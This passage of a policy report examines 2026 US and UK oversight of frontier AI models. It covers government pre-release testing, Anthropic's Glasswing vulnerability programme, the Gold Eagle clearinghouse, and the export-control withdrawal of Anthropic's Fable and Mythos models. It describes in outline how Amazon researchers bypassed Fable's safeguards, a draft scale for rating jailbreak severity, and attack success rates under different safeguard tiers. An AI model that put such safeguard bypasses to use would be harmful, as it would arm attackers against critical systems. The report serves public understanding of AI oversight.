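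OpenAI wants federal legislation that would have the US government lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. It argues that no state has the necessary expertise and resources. OpenAI would presumably also find one federal regime easier to deal with than several state ones.

### The American request to test first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

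On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which called the request a change of US policy in an article republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

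Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of the request. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied. When Anthropic announced the model's launch, it limited access to certain American organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access quickly. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But Ticong notes that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which had also been limited to selected American organisations.

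De Zoete played down the loss. He said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships with developers let it examine models from across the industry that represented jumps in capability, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The British government said that it was still working closely with both companies and with Washington, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

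The American reasoning makes some sense for models that are good at hacking, because a government might well want to repair its own systems before anyone abroad, even an ally, has such a model. But if AISI goes second, it might not be able to test in time. A developer may allow only a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and safeguards are easiest to change in those weeks.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, which would let developers share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan confirmed the reversal in a speech the next day and partly credited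 a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. But when asked how durable the arrangement was, the minister told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). That seems right, since a request from one White House office had been enough to put AISI's access in doubt.

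### CAISI's move towards the White House

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the new executive order, and to take down the announcement of its May agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials responsible. CAISI continued testing internally.

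The order caused friction inside the government. Some officials thought it had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross's work. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged officials to preserve the centre's power.

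By October the White House was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials into the White House, The Information reported. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier.

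On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political considerations could now affect findings on matters such as hacking and biological weapons, or that officials could soften results to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, also worries that treating model safety as a national security issue will lead to secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

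Others see an advantage in the move because CAISI might gain influence and perhaps money, both of which it needs. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, but said that President Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on the technology's risks.

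CAISI was already in a department run by a presidential appointee, so it was never independent of the president, and the new reporting line may matter less than the end of publication. When CAISI published its results, outside researchers could compare them with AISI's and the companies' own, as anyone can still do for o1. Without published results, nobody outside the government can tell whether the White House has influenced a finding. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI had not resumed them by early November.

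## Giving defenders early access to models that can hack

CAISI and AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but the company can choose to hold it back. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a system, steal data or take control. The model was also very good at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

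According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

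Outside testers also found a large jump in ability. Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

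### Partners and their findings

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they pay for its own product.

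On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a shift towards industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Between April and July the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners' figures come from a survey of a limited number of them, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the surveyed partners were the most active ones. The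 totals don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

### One flaw from discovery to installed patch

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, open-source software that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Devices rely on certificates to check that a website belongs to, for example, a bank. The model built an exploit that could forge these certificates, so an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

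Anthropic has published its general procedure for such flaws. Applied to wolfSSL, it involves at least four separate groups:

1. Anthropic runs the model on the code. The model reports a suspected flaw and may build an exploit to demonstrate it.
2. Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. They then write a report.
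3. The report goes privately to wolfSSL's maintainers, the people who look after the code. Anthropic publishes only a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw that does not reveal them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can later use the hash to check that the company has not changed its account.
4. The maintainers write a patch, a small change to the code that removes the flaw, and release it. Anthropic said in May that this took two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview.
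5. Manufacturers that use wolfSSL in their products add the patch to their own updates, and the owners of the devices install them.
6. Anthropic publishes the details. The usual convention is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

wolfSSL's maintainers had released their patch by 22 May. That protected nobody until step five, which neither Anthropic nor the maintainers control. If a hospital has a monitor that contains wolfSSL, it has to wait for the monitor's manufacturer and then find a time to take the machine out of use.

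### Thousands of reports, few patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The numbers for 2 November 2026 show how few had reached step four:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
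| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were only days old, but many maintainers are volunteers and were already overloaded. In May, Anthropic said several maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The outside firms that review Anthropic's reports can't keep up either, so Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review.

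Companies can move faster when they repair their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then used a less capable public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck calls the results a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in early September, while the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. Anthropic's count of 629 is higher but still supports his main point that flaws are being found much faster than they are being fixed. But both counts cover only open-source software and leave out what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own systems.

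Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. The figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is a poor measure of how useful the reports were. The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

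Garrity has tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovered, and attackers are known to have used only two. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the count would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Why Anthropic needs the government

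More money from Anthropic could pay for more reviewers and perhaps more maintainers, but other problems would remain. Several companies now have models that find flaws, and without coordination they may send the same volunteers the same reports. Anthropic also knows less than the government about which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, and therefore about which flaws are most urgent.

Companies have set up their own coordination schemes, but these favour their members. Through their Lightwell programme, IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 flaws in widely used Java software. Customers get the fixes directly, while everyone else waits for a public release, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). The two companies have not said which software is affected, so outsiders can't tell whether they are at risk.

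Anthropic seems to have anticipated this problem. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such work.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out its work:

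- coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, so that organisations don't duplicate one another's efforts
- find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- decide which repairs are most urgent and help to distribute patches

AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, take part voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent the next day that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk. He called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports.

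The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. An official said engineers from industry and government were working together to rank and fix vulnerabilities. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), the White House would not name the companies involved. Anthropic has said it supports the effort.

Much of the system already existed. Gold Eagle works through VINCE, a reporting platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the new parts as joint oversight by several agencies and the use of frontier AI to process reports. For a flaw like the one in wolfSSL, Gold Eagle could help check the report in step two and, in step five, tell hospitals and utilities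 which updates to install first.

It is hard to say how much Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities and ranking them, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A month later, most of the public information about it still came from the executive order. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, urged officials to record a baseline immediately, saying that without one nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

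Moussouris raised other problems in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. The Treasury had little experience in this work and lacked the relationships that CISA and the Center had built with researchers. There was no obvious source of new money, since the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

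Companies also worried that they could be sued for sharing information about cyber threats. A 2015 law protects them from some of these lawsuits, but as of late summer it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies thinking of joining Gold Eagle to check whether they would still be protected.

Some critics think the government should not run a clearinghouse at all. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for leaving disclosure to the AI industry under shared norms, with Glasswing as the example. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, said the private sector was doing a great job. He would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff, than create something new.

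These objections are strongest for finding and checking flaws, where companies have better models and, by most accounts, now sort real flaws from false ones fairly well. They are weaker for getting patches installed. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard and helps run a private scheme, said the government had an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. A small water utility may never have heard of wolfSSL, but it might act on a warning from a federal agency.

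In October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It did not include CISA, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

### Choosing the trusted partners

Trump's order also invites developers to give the government access first, for up to 30 days, to powerful hacking models that pass a classified threshold. Officials and the developer then choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model before its general release.

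Anthropic had already been choosing partners for Glasswing. By June it had announced two groups, about 200 organisations in total, though the newer organisations had to meet security requirements before they got access. Anthropic does not appear to have given an updated figure since. In October it merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

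A test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much the level of access matters. Anthropic gave the model ten challenges, each requiring a multi-stage cyberattack, and five attempts at each.

| Access | Who can get it | Successful attempts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 4 |
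| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised test attacks | 34 |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Not reported |

The model was the same each time and only the safeguards changed, so whoever approves an application decides whether the applicant can use the model to carry out attacks. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for the Specialized level, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Glasswing's existing members moved to this level without a new review for the models they were already using.

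Nobody has published criteria for the government's trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that outsiders therefore can't properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Anthropic's descriptions of its levels come close to such criteria, but they apply only to its own programme. They also don't explain how Anthropic and the government would choose between two banks that both qualify. That choice could matter commercially as well as for security, because the bank that got access first could repair its systems while its rival was still exposed.

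The case for secrecy applies mainly to partners' names and to security checks. A list of partners would show attackers where they might steal access to the model, and which organisations had probably not yet repaired their systems. Detailed rules might also help an impostor write a convincing application. Officials could still announce that, for example, water utilities above a certain size qualify, without naming any of them. Anthropic named its 11 launch partners on the first day, so it evidently did not consider even publishing names too dangerous.

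Secrecy is much easier to defend for the flaws than for the criteria used to choose partners. Moussouris warned that a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would be a "juicy target", because a thief who broke into it would not need to attack each software maker separately. Publishing the criteria would not add to that risk.

Small organisations may need a different kind of help. Trump told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. But few rural hospitals write their own software, so most would gain more from a patch than from a model that finds flaws. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities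 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products cannot tell the model to write an exploit. This would let many more organisations benefit without anyone deciding whether to trust each one with the model.

### When patches cause outages

Patching quickly is also risky. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed an NSA outage in November 2026 to patching flaws that AI had found. A patch changes code that other programs may depend on, so organisations normally test it before installing it. When many patches arrive at once, organisations have less time to test each one.

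Patching is riskier where software controls machinery. Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, warns that patches can cause cascading failures in such systems or force operators to shut them down when it is unsafe to do so. A power company might therefore reasonably wait until its next planned maintenance to fix a minor flaw.

Waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived, on average, seven days after exploits. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", which means first fixing the flaws most likely to affect critical systems and letting the others wait. An operator that can't patch a machine may still be able to protect it, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet.

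## The US review framework and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, also described how the government would review powerful models before their release. Companies could choose whether to take part. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Critics have since argued that no leading company can really refuse the review.

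### What Section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The text in the Federal Register describes four steps:

1. The government measures how well a model can hack, using a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models).
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model passes a threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser, but has the final say.
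3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

Under a final clause, Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models.

The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The NSA director also has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

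It is also unclear what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the developer could apparently go ahead, but knowing that the government might retaliate.

One reason to classify the benchmark is that foreign hackers who knew its contents could work out which attacks the government can detect, as Tech Policy Press explains. But most AI researchers have no security clearance, so the people training a model may not know whether it is likely to pass the threshold.

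Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, and AI companies had objected. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the clause disclaiming a licensing requirement as new too, though accounts of the leaked draft differ on this.

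### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. The department was applying export controls, which let a government restrict the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off all users because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

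The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

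The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. Sacks, giving the administration's side, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

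Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known.

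Anthropic later reported that when it tried to reproduce the results, several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

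Anthropic's account is the more detailed of the two, and its comparison with other models is the best public evidence about the technique. If the comparison is right, withdrawing Fable did little to prevent anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. But Anthropic had a product to defend, and neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the evidence outsiders would need to check its account. Officials may also have worried about what else the technique could unlock, a question the comparison would not settle.

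An unnamed official gave Axios a second reason for the order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Unlike the jailbreak, this reason explains why Commerce also restricted Mythos, which only approved partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass in the first place.

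### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

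Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for an emergency withdrawal looks weaker, but only Anthropic has publicly reported CAISI's opinion.

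The company also promised to assign engineers to work alongside government testers, provide computing power for their research, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It was already doing some of this work.

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

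- How much can the user do that existing tools don't already allow?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. With a shared scale, officials and the company could at least have seen which of these points they disagreed about. The scale would be more useful if the government also accepted it, because the companies drafting it sell products that could be withdrawn because of a high score.

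### OpenAI's limited release

Two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June.

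OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

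Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The restrictions had lasted less than two weeks, well within the 30 days in Trump's order. But the review that the order called for did not exist yet. Officials had until August to design it, so in June they were approving customers with no published rules.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials recall an AI model. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which allow the department to notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota,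 writes that Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out an odd mismatch between the rule Commerce cited, which concerns military intelligence agencies in a few countries, including Russia and China, and the restriction itself, which applied to foreigners from everywhere. Commerce did not explain how the models would help military intelligence. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

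The harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Sending an item abroad is an export. So is "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could argue that one of three things was the export:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when somebody uses Fable. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
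- **The answers.** The regulations cover information necessary for developing certain controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer might contain such information. Commerce restricted the whole model, though, including answers about cooking.
- **Access to the model.** A user types a prompt and gets a reply, without ever seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover.

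Commerce might reply that access can give the technology away through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is helpful but may not decide the matter, since a court could find that distillation gives away more than sharing object code does.

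In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House seems to have thought that existing law did not cover such remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had the power it used in June.

Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible, and Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The government had other options, but each had its own problems.

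| Authority | Why it might apply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The export control list | Commerce can list a technology and require licences for it | The Trump administration repealed the Biden-era rule that covered model weights |
| Emergency sanctions powers | They cover services, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia | Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
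| A 2019 order on communications technology | It concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American technology | It was aimed at imports and requires officials to identify particular adversaries |
| A new law | Congress could decide when the government may block a model | Congress has not passed one |

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the Commerce letter, arguing, among other things, that Fable's answers are informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If a similar case goes further, the First Amendment could matter as much as export law. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. If they treated a model's answers as speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

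### The secret framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to an official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials then briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private. People in the industry pointed out in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that other companies might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

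Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, said that such secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

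The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing records. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Hiding the test questions is sensible, for the same reason that schools hide exam papers. The government seems to have much less reason to hide the rest of the process, such as how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can object, because publishing those rules would not help anyone hack anything.

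### Who should be able to stop a release

Officials had a serious case for acting fast in June. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Fable had similar abilities behind safeguards, and a respected company had now found a way around them. Officials could not know over a weekend how far hackers might take the technique. Waiting could have led to attacks on targets such as hospitals and banks, while an unnecessary withdrawal would leave customers using an older product for a few weeks.

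That comparison leaves out some of the harm. Allied governments were using Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems, and the letter cut off their access too. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation relying on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Officials had also known about Mythos for two months, so an emergency can't explain why they had no better process ready. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted.

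Many critics accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but object to how it did so. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that officials now decide, without a law, what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turns down the Democratic National Committee. It calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

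Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, as does Anthropic. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including hacking and biological weapons. While complying with the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

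Others oppose giving the government this power at all. In May, when the order was still a proposal, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that any checkpoint eventually becomes a political tool for whoever inherits it. His example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for chatbots in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until the models conformed to "core socialist values". An American administration might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

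Loesel would rely on CAISI's voluntary testing instead. That is a reasonable answer to a proposal for a new power, but Commerce acted in June under existing export law and could have sent the same letter without Trump's order. Fable had also gone through government testing before its launch, and that did not prevent the dispute. To remove the danger Loesel describes, Congress would have to limit Commerce's powers under export law as well as refuse to create a licensing agency.

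Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University's Stern School of Business sees the order as a good start that did not go far enough. In Just Security, she argues that the NSA's benchmark could provide the objective threshold that a mandatory system would need. A common objection to licensing AI the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines is that nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, but she considers hacking an exception because a model either exploits a flaw or does not. She thinks a voluntary system can't do the main job of a safety rule because it does not bind a reckless company or one that changes its mind.

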